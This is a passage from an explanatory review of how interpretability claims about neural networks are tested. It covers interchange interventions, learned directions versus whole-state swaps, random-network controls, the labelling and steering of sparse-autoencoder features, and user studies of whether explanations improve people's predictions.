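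Doing the same for every possible swap, layer by layer, gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, even though the network never computes a − 7c. The map effectively contains a table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to keep different inputs apart and be able to produce each answer. The rotations that DAS normally uses can't hold such a table, because a rotation has to apply the same simple rule to every state.

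### Maps trained on random networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps, using a type of neural network that can be run backwards. They first returned to the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With rotations, IIA fell substantially at the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer held the comparisons there. With the flexible map, IIA was close to perfect at all three layers. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map still reached an IIA of more than 80%.

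In practice, flexible maps fit many algorithms but not all of them. For one algorithm, which copies the first object unchanged and does the rest in one step, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map. The flexible map exceeded 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but couldn't exceed 55% when there were 1.28 million. A perfect map probably exists but is too complicated for the mapping network to learn in full.

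Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as the one about John and Mary, and the proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear. At every model size, the map reached an IIA of 100% while the weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task, and their IIA was lower after training than before. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the two models started with the algorithm and partly lost it during training.

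Simpler maps gave a more believable picture. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout training. The IIA of a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This seems to favour rotations, though Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify that preference. In what they call the non-linear representation dilemma, simple maps may miss information that the model encodes in a complicated way, while complex maps may perform the computation themselves. There is no agreed way to decide how much complexity to allow.

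### Several algorithms for one network

An explanation is non-identifiable if the available tests can't distinguish it from a rival. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with several parts of it.

A pair of tiny circuits from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows how this can happen. Both circuits take four inputs, each 0 or 1. One compares the first two inputs, compares the last two, and outputs 1 if the two comparisons have the same result. (A comparison gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.)

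The other circuit works out the final answer from all four inputs in a single step and stores it in D2, which it then outputs. It also stores the comparison of the first two inputs in D1, but nothing reads D1.

A simple map makes the second circuit look like the first. It leaves D1 as it is and replaces D2 with a number that is 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 if they aren't. This new number always equals the comparison of the last two inputs. Here is what happens when a researcher swaps the first comparison:

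| | Base: 1, 1, 1, 0 | Source: 1, 0, 1, 1 | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison (D1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second comparison, according to the map | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D2, which is also the output | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the swap, both comparisons are 0, so the two-step algorithm predicts an output of 1. The circuit also outputs 1, because decoding the altered numbers changes D2. The prediction matches the output for every other pair of inputs too, so the two-step algorithm has an IIA of 100% on a circuit that works in one step. If the researcher had swapped D1 without using the map, the output would have stayed at 0.

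Neither description is wrong under the general definition of abstraction that Geiger and colleagues use. We get the same answer to every "what if" question from either one, as long as we translate the interventions along with the variables. The difference matters to someone who wants to change the circuit, because the two-step description suggests that disabling D1 should affect the output, but disabling it has no effect.

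Tests on the inputs are even less able to distinguish between algorithms. Both circuits output 1 exactly when an even number of inputs are 1. An algorithm that compared the first input with the third and the second with the fourth would therefore give the same output for all 16 combinations of inputs, and so would one that compared the first with the fourth and the second with the third.

### Restricting the map and testing it on new cases

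Philosophers faced a similar problem when asking what makes a physical system, such as a brain, count as running a particular computation. Geiger and colleagues recount that early answers required only some mapping from the system's states to those of the computation. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that this requirement was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers proposed the stricter requirement that the system's parts affect one another in the same pattern as the parts of the computation.

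Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make that requirement precise, which raises the question of which maps to permit. They warn that looser rules may allow too many claims about what a system represents, and argue that such questions are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction.

Testing on new inputs is enough to rule out the map in the proof, because that map is a table with no useful entry for inputs it wasn't built to handle. The test is less decisive against trained maps. The maps that scored 100% on random Pythia models did so on examples they hadn't trained on. Sutter and colleagues exposed the problem only by using different names in the training and test sentences, which produced a low IIA. A researcher who set aside sentences at random would have missed it.

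A wrong map can also generalize well. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP and the parasite features both worked on new sentences. So while failure on new cases is good evidence against an explanation, success mainly shows that the map didn't memorize its training examples.

The proof no longer applies if the map is restricted to rotations, but this restriction assumes that the model encodes the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information isn't encoded this way, such as the days of the week, which language models appear to arrange in a circle. If a model encodes a variable nonlinearly, a search limited to rotations may reject a correct explanation. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map when there is reason to believe the encoding is linear, and otherwise see no way to avoid weighing accuracy against complexity.

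Even rotations can give inflated results. Sutter and colleagues noticed that a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, and suggested the map might be partly learning the task itself.

### A part with more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026, preprint) examines this kind of inflation in detail. It starts from an odd pattern in published results, where swapping one learned direction often changes the output more than swapping the whole state that contains it.

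The effects of parts at right angles to one another approximately add up to the effect of the whole state. If one part has an effect of 3 and the whole state has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of about −2. Swapping only the first part makes it look powerful because the swap leaves out the rest, which would have offset most of its effect.

The reason is that a part's effect depends on two things. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w give how much the logit difference rises as each number in the state increases. For a direction d of length 1,

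effect of swapping along d ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

effect of swapping the whole state ≈ w · Δ

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two numbers. The two runs differ only in the first number, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output is equally sensitive to both, so w = (1, 1). The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w:

| What the researcher swaps | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
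| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The halfway direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction at right angles to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Swapping along the halfway direction has an extra effect because it changes the second number, which is the same in both runs. Swapping along the remaining direction reverses that change. If the output depends only on the second number (w = (0, 1)), swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant pathway pattern that Makelov and colleagues described.

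When every pair of inputs contrasts the same two answers, the largest possible effect depends on the angle θ between w and the average Δ:

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole state = ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.207 at 45 degrees, as in the example. In the models that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested, the median angle at the final state was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. They could therefore predict the largest effect before training any direction, with a median error between 2.1% and 5.6%, depending on the model.

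### Changing only the training objective

This gives the range of possible effects, but the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction's effect falls. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which decreases as the probability of the source's answer rises. Suppose the model gives that answer a probability of 80% when it runs on the source sentence. A swap that raises the probability to 99% has a lower loss than one that matches the 80%, even though a faithful copy of the source's state would not raise it that far.

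Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions with several objectives on 14 models, which had between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks. They began each comparison from the same random directions. These are the results at the final state, where swapping the whole state always gives a recovery of exactly 1:

| What the objective rewards | Typical recovery |
|---|---|
| The highest possible probability for the source's answer (cross-entropy) | 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model |
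| The same probabilities for every next word as in the source run | 0.91 to 1.06, depending on the model |
| The same logit difference as in the source run (squared error) | within about 3% of 1 |

With cross-entropy, recovery was reliably above 1 in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The network and data were the same across objectives, so most of the excess must come from the objective.

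The whole state may be a poor comparison if it also carries a second feature that works against the one under study. In one set of agreement tasks, for instance, the paired sentences differed in subject as well as grammatical number, such as "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, and cross-entropy still gave a recovery above 1 in all 84 cases, by about as much as before.

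Testing on new examples didn't generally remove the excess either. On one collection of factual questions, it remained in 223 of the 224 cases where an excess was possible. It often disappeared when the test sentences followed a different template, but in those cases often no direction could exceed the whole state anymore.

The same thing happens inside the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned directions with whole-state swaps at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 (about 90%). At 4,300, the learned direction changed the output even though swapping the whole state had no clear positive effect, either alone or together with another region. Most of these effects were small, with a median recovery of 0.04.

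Much of the excess came from attention. A learned direction can make later positions attend more to the altered position, even when swapping the whole state would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention at its base-run values, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while whole-state swaps kept 90% of their effect. Training the direction to match the whole state's effect at the same location also removed most of the excess.

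These findings change how to read published rankings. In CausalGym, the collection of grammar tests, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as a whole-state swap. If the DAS objective favours large effects, a high score doesn't show that DAS has located the grammatical feature more precisely than other methods.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code mixed up the word positions of the base and source sentences, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, simple probes and differences between averages scored close to the whole state, but DAS still scored above it.

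### Comparing a learned effect with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone reporting a learned effect:

1. Swap the whole state at the same location and measure the effect, with a confidence interval. Also measure how much that location adds when it is swapped together with one other region of the sentence, in case the two work jointly, and use the larger figure.
2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
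3. If the whole-state effect isn't clearly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that location.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with later attention frozen. The whole procedure takes at most five runs of the model per pair of sentences.

Their main example is a film review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Qwen2.5-0.5B has to finish it with a verdict such as "great" or "terrible". The figures are recovery scores, except for the ratio:

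| Location | Learned direction | Whole state | Ratio | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 0.01 |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The whole-state swaps suggest that "sweet" at layer 8 is more important than "cherished" at layer 10, although the learned direction alone would suggest the opposite. By layer 10, the network sends little information about the verdict through "cherished", and nearly all of the learned direction's effect there depends on changing how much attention the word receives.

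The check takes little effort and catches a common exaggeration, but it measures the size of an effect, not whether the explanation is correct. In the three-number network from Makelov and colleagues, the misleading mixed direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass with a ratio of 1. The direction in GPT-2's main representation that they accepted as genuine would have a ratio above 1, because it reduced the logit difference by more than the whole state did. A ratio above 1 therefore does not prove that a direction is spurious.

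The comparison also makes sense only when the explanation predicts that the model will give the source's own answer. In the adder, with the base 1, 3, 5 and the source 4, 5, 6, swapping a + b should give 14, but swapping the whole state gives 15. Because the two swaps have different targets, the effect of the whole-state swap is a poor guide to how large the effect of swapping a + b should be. For explanations like this, it is better to test whether the model gives the predicted answer across many different pairs.

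### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which described the successful probe on a random BERT network, argues for using randomly weighted networks as a control. The researcher gives a network of the same design new random weights, repeats the analysis, and compares the scores. The repeated analysis has to include every choice that could have improved the original result, such as searching for the best layer or training several maps and keeping one.

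With several random networks, the comparison gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If the trained network beats all 19 random ones, p is 1/20, or 5%. With fewer than 19 random networks, p can't get as low as the usual 5% threshold, however large the gap.

The control tests whether the network's design, the input text and the flexibility of the search can produce the score without any learning. For the flexible maps on the John and Mary task, they clearly can. Random Pythia models score 100%, so a trained model's high score is no evidence that it learned the algorithm. Researchers can also randomise only the part they are studying. Makelov and colleagues did this with GPT-2's MLP and found an even stronger effect, which counts against the idea that the original direction reflected something the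 MLP had learned.

A higher score on a trained network than on a random one is weak evidence for an explanation, because training changes almost everything about a network. The higher score shows that the search is picking up something the network learned, but that may not be what the explanation describes. For example, training on English gives a model both directions that the false rule about gender and verbs depended on, so that rule could easily score higher in a trained model than in a random one.

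The size of the gap matters too. In the task with two pairs of objects, the flexible map scored close to 100% on the trained network and just over 80% on a random one. If enough random networks were tested, that difference could be statistically significant, even though most of the score doesn't depend on the network's training.

Comparing the trained network with a random one also can't show whether the trained network uses a particular location. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that even where swapping the trained network's whole state does nothing, a learned direction may have a larger effect in the trained network than in a random one. That direction would pass the random-network control, and only the whole-state swap would reveal the problem.

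## Testing the labels given to features by steering them

In most of the experiments so far, researchers started with a property, such as the subject's number, and searched for a direction that encoded it. They can also collect the directions first and then work out what each one encodes. In this kind of work, a feature is a single neuron or a direction in a representation, and its label is a short description such as "references to coffee".

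### Where features and labels come from

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder instead, one of the tools that failed to improve predictions in the CHIVE tests. It learns to rewrite a state as a sum:

state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + constant

Each d is a learned direction, and each a is that feature's activation, meaning how much of the direction the state contains. Training favours sums in which nearly all the activations are zero. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B in their preprint *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. These autoencoders have 32,768 features at each layer, eight times as many as there are numbers in the state.

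There are too many features to label by hand, so the usual method is to run a large collection of texts through the model, pick out the passages where a feature is most active, and ask a language model what those passages have in common.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a BERT neuron can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex, and that the apparent concept changes with the dataset. They found the same for directions that combine several neurons. One cause they give is that any dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A researcher with a single dataset could therefore see a clear pattern and have little reason to doubt it.

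### Two claims in one label

The label "references to coffee" could mean that a feature is active when a text mentions coffee, or that it makes the model write about coffee. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is most active on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when amplified. Together these facts suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which a label based only on the activating texts would miss.

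The two claims therefore need separate tests. New texts can test the claim about activation. Testing the claim about the effect requires changing the feature:

ablated state = state − a × d

steered state = state + c × d

If the feature's activation is 3, ablation subtracts 3d, where d is the feature's direction. Steering adds c times d, where c is a chosen number that can be negative. If the label describes the effect correctly, ablation should make the labelled topic less likely on texts where the feature is active, and steering with a positive c should make it more likely on other texts.

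### Held-out texts and near misses

*Sparse Transformer*, an October 2026 preprint, uses a common version of the activation test. GPT-4o mini described each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most. It then used only the description to sort 20 new passages, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that didn't. Average accuracy was 87% for a network designed to keep most neurons inactive and 67% for an ordinary network of the same width, compared with 50% for guessing.

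A label's score depends on which passages the test includes. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found significantly lower scores on random passages than on a mixture of random and top-activating ones. A label that fits a feature's strongest activations may fit the weaker ones poorly.

Inactive passages can also make the test too easy. Ronge and colleagues found that a layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", apparently because it responds to the word piece "coff". Few randomly chosen passages mention coffins, so the label could score well despite being wrong. The test needs near misses to expose the error, meaning texts that the label excludes but a rival label would include.

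Ronge and colleagues found several other labels that fail on such texts. A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on the exposure of a photograph. Another, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself. A third, with a label about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

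Near misses can also show whether similar labels mark a real difference between features. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee, including one for café culture and one for coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label. For three of the five sets, the strongest response came from a feature other than the one the terms were chosen for.

### Label scores on random transformers

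A good activation score doesn't even show that the network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-network control described earlier to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, then judge from each label whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

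The AUROC was similar for trained and random networks in the larger models but differed more in the smallest ones. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. The labels on random networks therefore describe something real, because a random network still gives the same word similar states each time.

In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. So a label like "the word 'coffee'" can be perfectly accurate for a feature in a random network. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are, in addition to scoring their labels. Steering should also distinguish trained networks from random ones, since amplifying the coffee feature, however strongly, can't make a random network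 write about coffee.

### Describing a feature by its output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose writing labels from a feature's effects instead of from the texts that activate it. They use two methods:

- VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output weights, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. A language model then writes a label from the 50 highest and 50 lowest words.
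- TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random snippets of text and records which words' logits change most on average.

VocabProj takes a single multiplication but leaves out what the later layers do with the feature. TokenChange runs the model, so it includes their effect.

To test whether a label correctly describes a feature's effect on the output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues have the model continue openings such as "I think" while they amplify the feature, then repeat this with two random features. They give a judge model the label and the three sets of texts and ask it to pick the set that fits the label best, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. They adjust how strongly they amplify each feature so that all three change the model's next-word probabilities by about the same amount. Otherwise, the judge might pick the set that looks least like ordinary text.

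Labels based on activating texts did better on the activation test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15% to 30%. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. But a vague label can pass the output test, because it only has to fit the feature's texts better than it fits those of two random features.

The activation test in the same study is also easy to pass. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the first group activates the feature more on average. "References to coffee" would probably pass for the "coff" feature, because a model asked for neutral sentences is unlikely to write about coffins.

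### Steering at several strengths

When Ronge and colleagues steered the "coff" feature with a strength of −20, the result fitted the activation pattern and not the label. Llama had used "coffin" to complete a sentence about what five people lowered at a funeral, but the steered model used "casket".

Some labels passed this test. Steering a layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" at a strength of 2 changed the favourite drink Llama named from a margarita to coffee. At −2, it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

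Other features gave different results at different strengths. With a tennis feature at strength 1, the favourite sport Llama named changed from baseball to soccer. It changed to tennis only at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6 and 8, and by 8 the grammar had begun to break down. Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to show that such failures exist, and each rests on very few outputs. The examples don't show how often labels fail, and the switch to soccer could be due to chance.

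In the preprint *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested steering strengths more systematically. They argue that researchers should fill in a grid that combines several strengths with three kinds of edit: steering the feature alone, steering it together with related features, and steering in random directions. The usual check steers one feature at one strength, which fills in only one cell of the grid.

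Their clearest case is a Gemma feature whose label described disclaimers about being an AI, together with comparisons to humans. They asked Gemma open-ended questions, such as what fascinated it. Without steering, 97% of the replies contained a disclaimer. Steering the feature at a strength of −200 reduced this to 61%, roughly as expected from the label. But every reply now used a collective "we", up from 6%, and the text remained as varied as usual. The label doesn't mention this second effect, and a researcher who counted only disclaimers would have missed it.

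A Qwen feature with a similar label gave these results on questions such as "Are you sentient?":

- at −1000, 3% of replies contained a disclaimer;
- at −500, 73%;
- without steering, 88%;
- at +500, 34%;
- at +1000, none.

At +500, Qwen often replaced the disclaimer with musings about contemplation. This counts against the conclusion that the feature produces disclaimers, which negative strengths alone would have suggested, because amplifying such a feature should keep the rate of disclaimers high. The case is weaker than Gemma's because only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words. Automatic checks for very short or looping text flagged none of the 96, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend measuring the variety of words at every strength.

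They also screened the 50 Qwen features most closely associated with this kind of reply and found no other convincing case. They don't take this as evidence that such cases are rare, because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the steering strengths that changed its style. They had also written the labels from their own samples of replies, and a broader set of texts might have revealed the second effect.

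### Random directions of equal strength

Steering, like editing with a probe, needs to be compared with random edits of the same size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made this comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using a feature whose label concerned AI capabilities. The prompts, which were unrelated to AI, asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of how a car engine works and the steps for changing a tyre. Every edit had a strength of 17.9, about half the average length of the states at the edited layer. The intervals for the two suppression rows are calculated from the reported rates.

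| Edit | Outputs | Visibly broken | 95% interval | Variety of words (no steering = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled feature, suppressed | 24 | 3 (12.5%) | 4–31% | 0.27 |
| Random directions, negative strength | 120 | 0 | 0–3% | 0.90 |
| Labelled feature, amplified | 24 | 0 | 0–14% | 0.79 |
| Random directions, positive strength | 120 | 3 (2.5%) | 1–7% | 0.94 |

Suppressing the labelled feature cut the variety of words to about a quarter of normal. Random directions of the same length barely changed it, so the size of the edit can't explain the damage. But this result doesn't support the label, because a soup recipe shouldn't depend on a feature for AI capabilities. At this strength, the direction evidently affects something that the label leaves out.

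Amplifying the feature at a strength of 10 gives better evidence for the label. Words that Llama otherwise used mainly when asked about its interests then appeared in 50% to 80% of the outputs on these practical tasks, up from none, and most of the text stayed intact. The matching control would count the same words when steering with random directions.

"Equal strength" also has two meanings here. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen make the changes to the state equal in size, which tests whether the direction matters more than a random one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make the changes to the output equal in size, which tests whether the label describes the right kind of change.

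### How well labelled features steer

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced a steering benchmark called AxBench in 2025 and concluded that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. A judge model gives each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the labelled concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

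A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero.

In the preprint *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) argue that this result was partly due to poor labels and a poor choice of features. They took their labels from the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features that were often active in posts with a given tag but rarely in others, dropped those that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. With tags from several of the sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights.

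They conclude that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, although telling the model to include the topic still worked better. The result applies only to the best matches, so it shows that some labels describe a feature's effect correctly, but not that most do. Surprisingly, performance barely fell when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the check on the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a 2025 study by Dana Arad and colleagues that found features rarely score well on both activation and effect. Strict matching against labels that people wrote may pick out the few that do.

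### Random feature sets in attribution graphs

Researchers also label whole groups of features. An attribution graph shows which features influence one another and the model's answer to a particular prompt. In the preprint *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) automatically sorted the features in such graphs for Gemma 2 2B into labeled groups such as "Texas". They tested the labels by suppressing the groups for one item and amplifying those for another. In one case, this changed the model's answer for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne from Indianapolis to Saint Paul.

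For comparison, they drew random sets with the same number of features at each layer, all from outside the labelled groups. Both kinds of set got a search for the strength that worked best on each pair. The labelled sets produced the intended answer far more often:

- state capitals: 72.8%, compared with 0.7% for random sets;
- authors of books: 77.8%, compared with 0%;
- founders of companies: 41.7%, compared with 7.6%;
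- painters: 18.9%, compared with 1.1%.

However, in three of the four subjects, the random sets of features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled sets did. So if a researcher suppresses the features labelled "Texas" and the model stops answering "Austin", the cause may be general damage to the model rather than the loss of anything specific to Texas. General damage is a much less likely explanation when the model gives the specific new answer that the labels predict.

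## Checking whether people understand the model better

An accurate explanation can fail to help readers predict what the model will do. They may misread the explanation or apply it to cases it doesn't cover, and still feel that they understand. Researchers therefore need to measure people's feeling of understanding separately from their ability to predict the model's behavior.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

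The usual way to expose a false feeling of understanding comes from a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
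3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

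The wording of the question may be part of the cause. "How does this work?" can mean "How do I operate it?" or "How do its parts produce what it does?", and *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may answer the first question because it is easier. So a researcher who asks people how well they understand a chatbot may learn only how comfortable they are using it.

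A fall in the ratings doesn't show exactly what someone has failed to understand. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that people who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. The exercise seems to make people more modest in general. To find out what they know about a particular mechanism, we have to ask them questions with right answers.

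### Ratings and predictions for a loan model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, applied the idea to explanations of an AI model. Participants played private lenders on a website that showed each borrower's predicted risk of default. The model's 100 decision trees voted on each prediction, using seven facts about the borrower. The explanations used Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and a base rate (here 32%) among those facts. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

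Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 took part online by themselves. The online group began by studying the predictions without explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw the correct answers. These are their average ratings of their own understanding, from 1 to 7:

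| Rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing only the predictions | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised online participants' ratings, which then hardly changed until participants saw their results. After seeing them, 67% lowered their rating. The online participants had answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. The moderated group averaged slightly more, at 2.85.

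Describing the model in writing clearly lowered the ratings only in the moderated group, which had also spent much longer exploring the explanations (9.8 minutes on average, compared with 3.8). Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people who are willing to make the effort. Giving website users a text box to describe the model in their own words may therefore do little to correct their overconfidence.

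Each explanation covered one borrower, and people had trouble generalizing from it. Some made up rules from a few facts, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, and missed the effect of others, like gender.

The study is good evidence that people overrated their understanding, but it doesn't show whether the explanations helped them predict the model. Chromik and colleagues tested participants' predictions only once, after everyone had seen the explanations. Participants may have done better than chance because of common sense about loans or what they had learned from the model's predictions alone.

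### Comparing with people who saw no explanation

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tried to isolate the effect of explanations on how well people predict a model's behavior. It compared five explanation methods on text and tabular data and found clear improvements in very few cases. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, helped people predict models that classify tabular data. A method based on typical examples helped them predict what a model would do when its input changed. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate how much the explanations helped.

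In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on explanations of individual units in a network that classifies photographs. A common way to explain a unit is to generate a synthetic image that activates it as strongly as possible, by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels. Supporters say this isolates the cause of the unit's activity, whereas real photographs might mislead, because a unit that responds to dogs' eyes will also be active on photographs of whole dogs.

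If synthetic images reveal what causes a unit to activate, people who have seen them should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the unit's activity. Most participants saw nine reference images for a unit, then two copies of a new photograph, each with a square patch in a different place. They chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. The researchers had placed one patch where it reduced the activity most and the other where it reduced it least. They assigned 50 people to each kind of reference image, and another 50 did the task without reference images.

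| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% ± 4 |
| Natural photographs | 67% ± 3 |
| Both kinds | 67% ± 3 |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% ± 3 |
| None | 60% ± 3 |

The last group, which saw no explanation, scored 10 points above guessing, perhaps by assuming that the main object in the photograph mattered most. A rule of always keeping the main object visible was right 63% of the time. The synthetic images added another 7 points, with a margin of about 5 if we combine the two reported margins. Without the last group, we would have credited the images with all 17 points. By the normalised gain measure used earlier for models' self-explanations, the images removed 7 of 40 points of error, or about 18%.

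Synthetic images showed no sign of being better than photographs, although the margins of error allow a difference of a few points either way. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored 69% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs, so lack of expertise doesn't explain the result. The test covered one network and one kind of change to the image, so a task that needed finer distinctions might favour the synthetic images. In an earlier experiment by the same group, where people chose between two different photographs, natural examples helped more than synthetic ones.

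### Measuring confidence and accuracy together

A study that combines the strengths of these designs would go as follows:

1. Assign people at random to see the explanation or to spend the same time on the same examples without it.
2. Before and after, ask both groups to predict the model's behaviour on changed cases they haven't seen, and to state the chance that each prediction is right.
3. Include cases where the explanation and its most plausible rival lead to different predictions.
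4. Compare how much each group's accuracy and confidence changed, and tell people their results only at the end.

Then, for either accuracy or confidence,

effect of the explanation = change in the group that saw it − change in the group that didn't

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

Suppose a model always makes the verb match the first noun in the sentence, and the explanation wrongly claims that it matches the subject. The two rules agree on "The keys near the cabinet" but not on "Near the keys, the cabinet", which this model would continue with "are". Each test has 20 new sentences, 12 on which the rules agree and 8 on which they differ. These are invented results for such a study:

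| Group | Confidence | Correct where the rules agree | Correct where they differ | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups, before | 70% | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| No explanation, after | 74% | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| Explanation, after | 90% | 98% | 3% | 60% |

The explanation raised readers' confidence from 74% to 90% but left their overall accuracy unchanged, so it made them more overconfident by 16 points. They did learn something from it, since their predictions follow the subject rule more consistently, but that made them wrong more often where the model breaks the rule. If the test had used only sentences like "The keys near the cabinet", accuracy would have risen from 90% to 98% and the explanation would have looked like a success.

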